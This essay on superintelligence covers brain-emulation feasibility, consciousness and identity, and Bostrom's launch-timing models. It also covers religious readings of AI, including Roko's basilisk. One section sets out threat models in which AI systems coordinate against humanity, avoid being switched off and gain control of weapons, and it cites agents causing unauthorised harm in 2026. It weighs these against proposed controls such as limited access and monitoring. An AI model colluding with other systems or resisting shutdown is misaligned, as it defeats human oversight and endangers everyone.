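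The computing power to run a fairly simple model of a human brain already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, which is optimistic, simulating a human brain would take up to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. A few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the arithmetic. But each chip holds only 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take 16,000 to 32,000 of them, and they would have to exchange signals very quickly. Modelling individual molecules would take vastly more computing power.

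The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years. This looks very unlikely if "emulate" means copying a particular mouse, because the best map covers a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it does not give the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of each cell. Strength also varies between individuals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared two flies and found that strong connections were mostly the same in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount. One type of cell needed for learning was almost twice as common in one fly as in the other. An average brain of the species would therefore not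 replace a scan of the individual.

The table separates what cleverer analysis might recover from what people would still have to measure.

| Missing information | What inference could do | What still needs measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Programs already estimate this from images | Samples to check the estimates |
| Strength of a synapse | Estimate it from the synapse's size and shape | Recordings and scans of the same animals, to learn the relationship |
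| Receptors and ion channels | Guess them from the type of cell | The molecules themselves, which electron microscopes mostly miss |
| Hormones and other chemical signals | Model their spread once the sources are known | Many more of these signals in living brains |
| How synapses change with experience | Suggest and compare rules of learning | Brains that learn over days, months or years |

The best hope for inferring a brain's function from its structure is to learn how the two are related in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply the relationship to larger brains. As with AlphaFold, this would first require a large collection of measurements, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that paired data on structure and function are extremely rare. They also warn that many different model settings often fit the same passive recordings, so researchers have to disturb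 neurons and observe the response. A superintelligence would face the same problem, because reasoning about a scan could not distinguish two sets of synapse strengths that look identical in it.

New techniques could make preserved brains easier to scan. In expansion microscopy, technicians make brain tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, and they can label particular molecules at the same time. Because preserved tissue keeps, thousands of microscopes could work on different slices of one brain. Living brains are harder to record because light and electrodes can reach only a limited number of cells without doing harm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

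A scan might capture a person's memories without recording the brain's electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until that activity stops, and the patients usually wake with their long-term memories intact. Those memories must therefore depend on lasting physical structure, though some of it may be too small for present scans to show.

Whether uploading could happen quickly depends mainly on scale separation, meaning whether a model can reproduce a mind without including the brain's finest physical details. If modeling synapses and a few hundred types of molecule is enough, a superintelligence with many laboratories could plausibly learn from animals how these parts work and build the scanners within decades. Better reasoning would help far less if the model needed much finer detail.

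### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Sandberg and Bostrom treat consciousness as a separate standard from accurate behaviour, and leave it aside. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that an accurate emulation would be conscious in 1995. It runs as follows:

1. Surgeons replace a conscious woman's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did.
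2. Her behaviour therefore never changes. She goes on saying that a tomato looks bright red.
3. If the final brain of chips has no experiences, they either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.
4. It is implausible that replacing one neuron could end all her experience.
5. It is also implausible that her experience faded, because she would then have had only dim sensations while sincerely believing that they were vivid, with nothing wrong with her reasoning.
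6. So the brain of chips is probably conscious.

Chalmers accepted that steps 4 and 5 are judgements of plausibility and that the alternatives involve no contradiction.

John Searle argued, by contrast, that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. A mind has thoughts about things, he claimed, while a program only manipulates symbols according to formal rules, which is not enough to produce such thoughts. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the comparison supports his argument only if consciousness is more like rain than arithmetic, and the two sides disagree about that.

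Searle also imagined a patient who goes blind while her neurons are being replaced with chips, and who hears her own voice say, against her will, that she can see. Chalmers replies that her horror would be a new thought, even though every chip does exactly what the old neuron did. Searle would have to accept that a person's thoughts can change completely without any change in how the parts of her brain affect one another. That is hard to accept, but someone who believes that the biological material matters could accept it.

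Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, leads to a different objection. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi calls this degree of integration Φ. Chips wired together like neurons might have a high Φ, so the woman in Chalmers's story could stay conscious. An ordinary computer has a very low Φ whatever program it runs, because each of its transistors directly affects only a few others. An emulation on such a computer would therefore have almost no experience, even if it talked exactly as she did.

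Chalmers's argument also extends to surgeons replacing larger and larger groups of neurons with a computer that calculates their signals, until one computer does the work of the whole brain. Supporters of the theory then have to say that the patient's experience disappeared while she went on describing it, so they must reject step 4 or 5. They accept this because they think behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness. Scott Aaronson calculated in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi agreed that such a grid would be conscious. In 2025 a large experiment contradicted some predictions of both this theory and its main rival.

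More intelligence might not settle the dispute, because asking an emulation whether it is conscious doesn't show whether it is. An accurate emulation of someone who says she is conscious will say the same, whether or not it has any experience. Both hypotheses predict the same words, so the words are not evidence for one over the other. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that minds can run on different materials. That follows only if one already doubts that a faithful copy could talk about experience without having any. A superintelligence might still find a contradiction in one of the theories, or an argument that nobody has thought of.

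### Whether it would be the same person

Even a conscious emulation might be a new person who merely remembers the old one's life. Derek Parfit examined cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the hardest is the case of two copies. Suppose technicians scan a woman called Anna, which destroys her brain:

1. Any emulation with Anna's memories, beliefs and character is Anna.
2. A computer can run the same scan twice, which produces two such emulations, A and B.
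3. So A is Anna, and B is Anna.
4. If A and B are each the same person as Anna, they are the same person as each other.
5. But A and B are different people, since they can have separate conversations and someone could delete A while B carried on.

The conclusion is a contradiction, and most philosophers blame the first premise. One repair is to require that only one emulation exist. Whether Anna survives as A would then depend on whether someone in another building had started B, although B has no effect on A. Others hold that Anna is a living animal, so she dies in the scan however many copies exist. They have to explain why most people think she would go with her brain if surgeons moved it into another body.

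Parfit drew the more radical conclusion that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, and that a person can have this with two successors at once. On this view, Anna should regard the scan as about as good as ordinary survival, even if neither copy is strictly her. Many people find this hard to accept when the original is still alive. If a harmless scan had produced the copy, and Anna then learned that she would die on Thursday, the copy's good health would probably not console her. Parfit thought her fear would be natural but mistaken.

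Replacing neurons gradually, as in Chalmers's story, leads to the same contradiction, because someone can copy Anna's brain once it is software. Gradual replacement might seem safer because there is no moment at which she dies.

A superintelligence would have little to discover about whether an uploaded copy of Anna would still be Anna, because people who disagree about this can agree on what happens to her neurons and what each copy remembers. Parfit compared the question to asking whether a club that closed and reopened years later with the same name and rules is the same club. If people have souls, there is a further fact to discover, but a copy would remember being Anna whether or not her soul had moved to it. Anyone offered a destructive scan would have to decide without knowing whether they would survive, and the emulation's later claim to have survived would not be evidence either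 way.

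## Whether the danger depends on god-like power

A machine that could never reach another star or upload a mind might still overpower people. Writers on catastrophic risk have described two main ways this could happen. In the argument from invention, a superintelligence develops technology that people cannot counter. In the argument from numbers, a huge population of machines with roughly human abilities prevails because of its size and the extensive access people have already given it. If the claim of god-like power is exaggerated, the argument from invention becomes much weaker, but the argument from numbers hardly changes.

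### The argument from invention

Yudkowsky gave a version of this argument in a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, and Bostrom gave another in *Superintelligence*. Both used molecular manufacturing as an example. In outline, the scenario has four steps:

1. The machine becomes far better than people at research.
2. It works out, mostly by thinking, how to design molecular machines.
3. Laboratories make simple versions, which help to build better ones.
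4. The machine uses the resulting factories to make weapons faster than any government can respond.

The scenario depends on the headroom premise for the machine, the discovery premise for the design, and the feasibility and speed premises for turning the design into weapons before anyone can stop it. Nobody has shown that molecular manufacturing would work, and even if it did, building the factory could be slow. If it required ten generations of machines, and each took three months to build and test, the process would last two and a half years, which would give people much longer to notice and respond than if it took days.

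Supporters can reply that molecular manufacturing is only an example. Biological weapons already exist, and a machine somewhat better than people at designing weapons might not need a new kind of factory. But the argument depends less on superintelligence if the machine has less to invent.

### The argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that each system can do whatever a person can do working remotely at a computer, and that the systems coordinate against humanity. He leaves why they might do so for later posts.

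Karnofsky's estimate of how many systems there would be starts from the cost of training. Once a company has trained a system, it can use the same computers to run copies. If training took C operations and each copy needs c operations a second, the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

N = C / (c × 3.2 × 10⁷)

where 3.2 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. For example, if C is 10³⁰ and c is 10¹⁴, N is about 300 million. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million copies, which is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

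The estimate assumes that a system takes far less compute to run than to train, but newer models often solve hard problems by computing for much longer before they answer. If a human-level system needed a hundred times as much compute to run, N would fall from 300 million to three million. That would still be a large workforce, but it would have to grow much more to rival humanity.

Karnofsky expects people to give the machines the power that numbers alone would not, because companies and governments would find it profitable to use AI in business decisions, robots and perhaps weapons. He compares the danger to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He also thinks so many systems would probably find a way to avoid being switched off, which is one of the more speculative parts of his case.

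Some people object that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that these checks would fail if the systems prefer to cooperate with each other against people. Copies of one model have the same training, which might make cooperation easier, but rival companies' models could have conflicting goals.

The table shows how the main objections affect each argument.

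| Objection | Argument from invention | Argument from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may level off near the human level | Defeats it | No effect |
| Experiments limit the pace of discovery, as in Luuk's simulations | Weakens it considerably | Little effect, since existing technology may be enough |
| Molecular manufacturing may not work | Removes its best-known example | No effect |
| Chaos limits prediction | Weakens any plan that needs long-range forecasts | Little effect, since it assumes no superhuman foresight |
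| AI systems may not cooperate with one another | No effect if one machine acts alone | Could defeat it |
| Computing power may be too scarce for so many copies | Little effect | Could defeat it |
| People may refuse to give AI systems much control | Weakens it | Could defeat it |

In 2026 AI agents caused unauthorised harm in the real world without god-like ability, though on nothing like the scale that Karnofsky describes.

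### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can prevent both kinds of defeat by limiting what AI systems control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (April 2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools.

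On this view, a loss of control would happen in two steps. Growing capability would first give AI systems great power, and the systems would then act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step and rely on giving the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining so much power, and suggest giving each one only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so their case does not require AI progress to stop.

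Part of their evidence is that people adopt new technology slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

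Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while regulators revoked Cruise's licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media developed differently, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a serious gap in a reply to Karnofsky, because military systems are one way the machines he describes might gain control of weapons.

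They also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to tests in which the person persuaded loses nothing, or gives up only a £20 bonus to charity. A machine that was better than people at raising money for charity would not refute their prediction about persuasion, because many people give willingly.

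The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology does not determine human ability, because people forecast better when they have better data, training and tools, including AI. This is a good answer as long as the AI tools are reliable, but in Karnofsky's scenario the systems people rely on may join the other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need ways to control systems whose goals people cannot trust, which they think is possible without scientific breakthroughs.

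Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change by 2035, but argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made at Apple, and asks what would then be left for human brains to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time specifying tasks and supervising AI, but supervisors who no longer make the decisions might gradually lose the ability to judge them.

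Farrell and Shalizi (2026) also emphasise institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, they criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. But institutions limit AI only if people maintain the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and by their own reasoning, AI would be more dangerous if armies and companies gave it wide authority with little supervision. They therefore disagree with Karnofsky mostly about how much control people will hand over, and much less about how intelligent the machines will be.

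### The case for haste

Some people use the promise of god-like power to argue for building superintelligence quickly. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that people would never meet their climate goals anyway and should commit fully to data centres for AI. The hope is that AI will later solve climate change, although the data centres make it worse for now.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, the draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, argues that such benefits are too unlikely to justify the risk. Climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, arrive in time, cost little enough and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution. The chapter adds that a system limited enough to build soon might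 lack the abilities the problem requires, while one free enough to find overlooked solutions could also choose goals that harm people.

The point about cooperation is strong, because governments can decline to carry out even a brilliant plan. The chapter's doubts about how soon a useful superintelligence could arrive are weaker, because they rest largely on the failings of systems from 2024 and earlier, before the 2026 results in mathematics and physics. The chapter also says little about medicine, where a new treatment can help people without an agreement between governments.

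Medicine is the main benefit of superintelligence in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will die without advanced AI too, and that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

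His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This requires much less than god-like power, since the machine only has to end ageing. But the result depends heavily on how likely that is and on how much people value years in the distant future. The table applies the same comparison to other assumptions. Discounting at 3 per cent a year means that a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today.

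| What superintelligence would bring if it did not kill everyone | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97 per cent |
| A one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77 per cent |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3 per cent a year | 44 per cent |
| 60 years | 33 per cent |
| A one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40, discounted at 3 per cent a year | 7 per cent |

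The case for building a superintelligence quickly therefore depends more on extraordinary scientific ability than the case for danger does. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could end ageing should accept far less risk to build one, but that doubt doesn't weaken Karnofsky's argument about the danger.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, although people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but in the meantime people die of other causes. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which has no discounting, these effects balance when the risk has fallen to

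(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Under the model, if safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that takes a little over nine years. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4 per cent, which takes just under four years. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch immediately at a risk of 50 per cent, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

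Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years. He warns that a badly planned pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He also accepts that it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if people could expect medicine to slow ageing greatly without superintelligence, though he does not estimate how likely such medical progress is.

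The models count only people who are already alive. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says they leave out other important factors, and he does not claim that they support any particular policy. Including future generations can reverse the conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely. If civilisation could otherwise last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million years of civilisation on average, far more than the century lost to a hundred-year delay.

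In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept even more. He concluded that spreading better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

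## Superintelligence studied as a religious idea

Much of the case for building superintelligence quickly depends on the promise that people now alive might never die. Religions have made this promise for thousands of years, often along with the end of the present world and the resurrection of the dead. Since the 2000s, several scholars of religion have argued that predictions about superintelligence repeat these promises in technical language. These scholars mainly want to explain where the predictions came from and how they influence people. Other writers treat the resemblance to religion as a reason to reject the predictions.

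### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gave the best-known analysis. In his field, an apocalypse is a revelation that God will soon replace the present order with a better one, so believers look forward to it. Geraci explained in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses have three main elements: people feel alienated in this world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robots and AI.

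His main examples are two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The table lists the parallels Geraci (2010) draws in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*.

| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Forces of evil make good people suffer | *Mind Children* describes death as a "wanton loss of knowledge and function" | In both books, bodies limit how well and how long people can think |
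| A coming break | God will soon defeat evil | In both books, computers improve exponentially and overtake people | *The Singularity Is Near* predicts a singularity within decades |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | In *Mind Children*, people copy their minds into machines | In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a virtual body is enough for a virtual world |
| A heaven for minds | God founds a kingdom free of evil | In *Robot*, a "Mind Fire" of thought spreads through space | In *The Singularity Is Near*, "dumb" matter becomes intelligent and the universe wakes up |

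Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them. They think a person is a pattern, so a good enough copy would be the same person. The case of Anna's two copies shows why that is doubtful. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, draw another parallel, in the order of events. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God creates the New Jerusalem. In the AI version, technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

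The parallels are close but incomplete. Nearly all the AI authors reject the God of Judaism and Christianity and attribute the change to evolution and technology. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil describes a last judgement that separates the righteous from the wicked. Another of Geraci's authors, the engineer Kevin Warwick, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Geraci uses Japan to show that engineers could think about robots differently. When Japanese factories began installing robots, Shinto priests often held ceremonies for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the "buddha-nature", the potential for enlightenment, although he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Neither the ceremonies nor Mori's view involves an escape from the body or a sudden end to the present age. The comparison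 is good evidence that religious background affects what people expect of robots, but it can't show which expectations are right.

Some scholars trace the apocalyptic view of superintelligence to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian monk. He divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and expected the last age to bring direct spiritual knowledge. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that this idea encouraged Europeans to see technical progress as preparation for the end of history.

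In 2024 an artist who works with AI extended the comparison to Kurzweil's six "epochs", matching physics and biology to the age of the Father, brains and technology to the age of the Son, and the merger with machines and the awakening of the universe to the age of the Spirit. The fit is loose, because almost any optimistic six-stage history would divide into three ages this way. The artist's larger complaint is that the idea of a single machine that saves everyone leaves no room for other cultures' ideas about minds and spirits. Syed Mustafa Ali, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, similarly criticises Geraci for overlooking race and colonialism.

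### Theistic conceptions of AI

The anthropologist Beth Singler studies people who talk about AI as if it were a god, including many who have no interest in superintelligence. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), Singler collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that used the title phrase. Some came from people whose videos had found a large audience, and one quoted a Lyft driver who had had a good day. Only 26 included explicitly religious elements such as prayers or altars, and many of the writers were joking. Singler argues that the jokes still matter because they make an idea familiar and can help a new religious movement gain acceptance.

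She draws on Randall Reed, another scholar of religion, who points out that people imagine a superintelligence with three traditional attributes of God: omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence. They disagree about whether it would have a fourth, perfect goodness. Bostrom, for example, argues that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

In *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025), an interview published by his university, LMU Munich, the theologian Christoph Heilig says that Jews, Christians and Muslims believe in a God who exists outside the universe and is the reason anything exists. He says a superintelligence would be more like a Greek or Roman god, who belonged to the universe and controlled part of it. He still calls the imagined machine a deity, mainly because its supporters have an eschatology, a doctrine about the final destiny of people and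 the world.

One explanation for religious ideas about AI is that people who have stopped believing in God use AI to fill the gap. Singler objects that this explanation can depend on the assumption that religion retreats as science advances, which historians and sociologists dispute. She also objects that it treats religion as a response to need, which leaves out people who take part because they enjoy its beauty, grew up with it or saw it spread online. The tweets she studied offer some support for her view, since many mention "algorithm gods" in the plural, which is odd if AI is replacing the one God of Christianity. Religious transhumanists are better evidence against the explanation, because they have added hopes about technology to a faith they still hold.

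In *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (2023), Giulia Evolvi reads Singler's article as an argument against disenchantment, the theory that science and technology gradually remove magic from the way people see the world. The tweets are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Many atheists say "thank God", and a driver who says they feel blessed by an algorithm may only mean that the app sent good customers.

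In *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, Isbrücker (2024) describes superintelligence as a spectral figure, a being that doesn't exist but that people already treat as independent and inevitable. Isbrücker borrows the term "enchanted determinism" from Kate Crawford and Alex Campolo, who use it for the belief that AI systems are beyond human understanding and yet reliably predict what will happen. Some TikTok users, for example, take a well-chosen video as a message meant for them. Isbrücker worries that a focus on paradise or extinction draws attention away from the small group of people who design today's systems. That would be a reason to pay more attention to those people, but it doesn't show that the extreme outcomes are impossible.

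### Religious language in the industry

Some of the most religious language comes from the heads of technology companies. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared developers to the man in a horror story who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. In November 2023 Sam Altman told the *Financial Times* that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were channels to its one real product, "magic intelligence in the sky".

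*The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with bad goals at a company retreat. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained in a June 2024 interview that others in the industry talked almost as if they thought they were creating God.

These remarks had different purposes. Musk was warning people, and Altman was describing a product that customers would reach over the internet. Zuckerberg was promoting a future with many AI systems made by different people, so it suited him to make his rivals' plans for a single system sound like a cult.

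Others have taken such language more literally. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski cites Altman's phrase and Sutskever's chant as signs of worship, and writes that Altman expects an omnipotent machine. Altman is more cautious in his June 2025 essay about how intelligent machines could become.

Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) summarises a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, who compares AI developers to priests who prophesy doom and promise salvation. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds an old religious split in today's arguments, between those who fear a final climax to history and those who want to hurry it along. The second group now includes accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and often justify this with ideas from thermodynamics.

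### Roko's basilisk and Pascal's wager

The clearest parallel between superintelligence and a traditional argument about God began as a post on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. In July 2010 a user called Roko described a future machine that would punish people for failing to help build it. Readers named the idea Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. The argument runs as follows:

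1. People may one day build a superintelligence whose goal is to do as much good as possible.
2. The sooner it exists, the more suffering it can prevent, so it would want people in the past to have helped build it.
3. It cannot contact the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and refused to help, some of them will help out of fear.
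4. The machine therefore has a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out the punishment.
5. If those people have died, it can punish accurate simulations of them.
6. So anyone who has read the argument should help to build the machine.

The machine would gain nothing by punishing people who have never heard of the threat, because they cannot respond to it. On this reasoning, just reading the argument is dangerous.

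Punishing people after the machine exists cannot make it exist any sooner, so step 4 relies on ideas about decision-making that Yudkowsky had developed and LessWrong's members often discussed. Suppose a man is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will rescue him only if he will pay her $100 when they reach town. Once in town, he gains nothing by paying, but she would not have rescued him if he weren't going to pay, so he is better off being someone who pays. The basilisk argument applies the same reasoning to threats instead of promises.

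Blaise Pascal's wager, published in 1670, also uses an uncertain but enormous outcome to justify action now:

1. God may exist, and reason cannot settle whether he does.
2. If he exists, believers gain infinite happiness.
3. If he does not, they lose only the finite cost of a religious life, c.
4. So for any probability p greater than zero that God exists, the expected value of belief is

p × ∞ − (1 − p)c = ∞

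and everyone should try to believe. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* gives the popular version, in which unbelievers also risk hell. Pascal's calculation needs only the reward.

The basilisk works with finite numbers. If the punishment is L times as bad as one unit of cost, helping costs c units, and the machine has a probability p of existing and carrying out the threat, a person should help when

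pL > c

If the punishment is a billion times as bad as the burden of helping, a probability of one in 500 million is enough to justify helping. The table lists the standard objections and how they affect each argument.

| Objection | Pascal's wager | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Other gods or machines are possible | Another god might punish believers | Another machine might punish people who helped the first |
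| People cannot choose their beliefs | A problem, although Pascal advised acting like a believer until belief came | No problem, because the machine wants only work and money |
| Infinite values make the calculation useless | Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected value | No problem if the punishment is finite |
| The promised outcome may not follow | God might not reward faith that comes from self-interest | The machine would waste resources by punishing people after it exists |
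| People can refuse as a group | No effect, since God's existence does not depend on belief | If nobody helps, nobody builds the machine |

The possibility of other gods or machines does the most damage. If p₁ is the probability of a machine that punishes people who refused to help and p₂ is the probability of one that punishes equally harshly those who did, the condition becomes

(p₁ − p₂)L > c

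When the two probabilities are equal, the left side is zero, however terrible the punishment. Someone who accepts the basilisk therefore needs a reason to think the first machine is more likely. Believers can at least cite scripture or religious experience in support of a particular God, but nobody has comparable evidence about a particular future machine.

The basilisk also has a weakness that the wager does not. The desert driver can judge the stranded man's intentions from his face, but people have no such way to judge a machine that does not exist. If their guesses about the machine do not depend on what it will really do, it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. People can also decide never to give in to blackmail, and a machine that knew this would have no reason to threaten them.

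Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic, which made the basilisk famous. Singler's *dont read this post* (2016) quotes a notice saying that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, the ban lasted five years, and people later dismissed reports of panic as exaggerated or unimportant. Yudkowsky has since said that he never accepted the argument and was angry because Roko had published an idea that Roko himself considered dangerous.

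In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler treats the episode as implicit religion, meaning secular belief or behaviour with features of religion. The Last Word on Nothing quotes her remark that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopt religious ideas, and Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* repeats it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further, calling Roko's idea a "literal" example of formal religious belief. That is too strong, because few people on the forum seem to have accepted the argument and the forum's founder rejected it.

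Heilig applies a similar comparison to people who would sacrifice a great deal now for the chance of vast numbers of happy digital minds. He says that if "mere possibilities" may decide what people do, people should also consider the possibility that God exists. This is a good objection to multiplying a tiny probability by Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ possible lives. It is much weaker against people who think AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, because most people would take precautions against a risk that large without considering astronomical numbers of possible lives.

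### Whether the resemblance is evidence

First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, written the day before a predicted Second Coming, compares the singularity with the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Believers expect each to happen at a specific moment, and the post claims that both beliefs depend on faith. The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". An argument that superintelligence is therefore a delusion would need something like these steps:

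1. Predictions about superintelligence have the structure of religious prophecy.
2. So people believe them because of inherited hopes and fears, and not because of evidence.
3. Every earlier prophecy with this structure has failed.
4. So the predictions are unjustified and probably false.

Geraci comes close to this argument in his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*. He writes that the parallels with religion "call into question" the likelihood of transcendent machines, and that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he admits that Moravec and Kurzweil can point to measurable progress, which is better evidence than a dream. He also objects, on grounds unrelated to religion, that exponential growth cannot last for ever and that software that suggests replies to emails is a long way from a god-like machine.

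Geraci also judged that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s. The prophecy contains claims with very different prospects. Geraci's judgment is still roughly true of uploading, since nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm, but the mathematical results of 2026 show that it no longer holds for machine intelligence.

The usual reply is that the debunking argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it resembled the biblical creation. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every direction in the sky, which is what a hot, dense early universe would have left behind.

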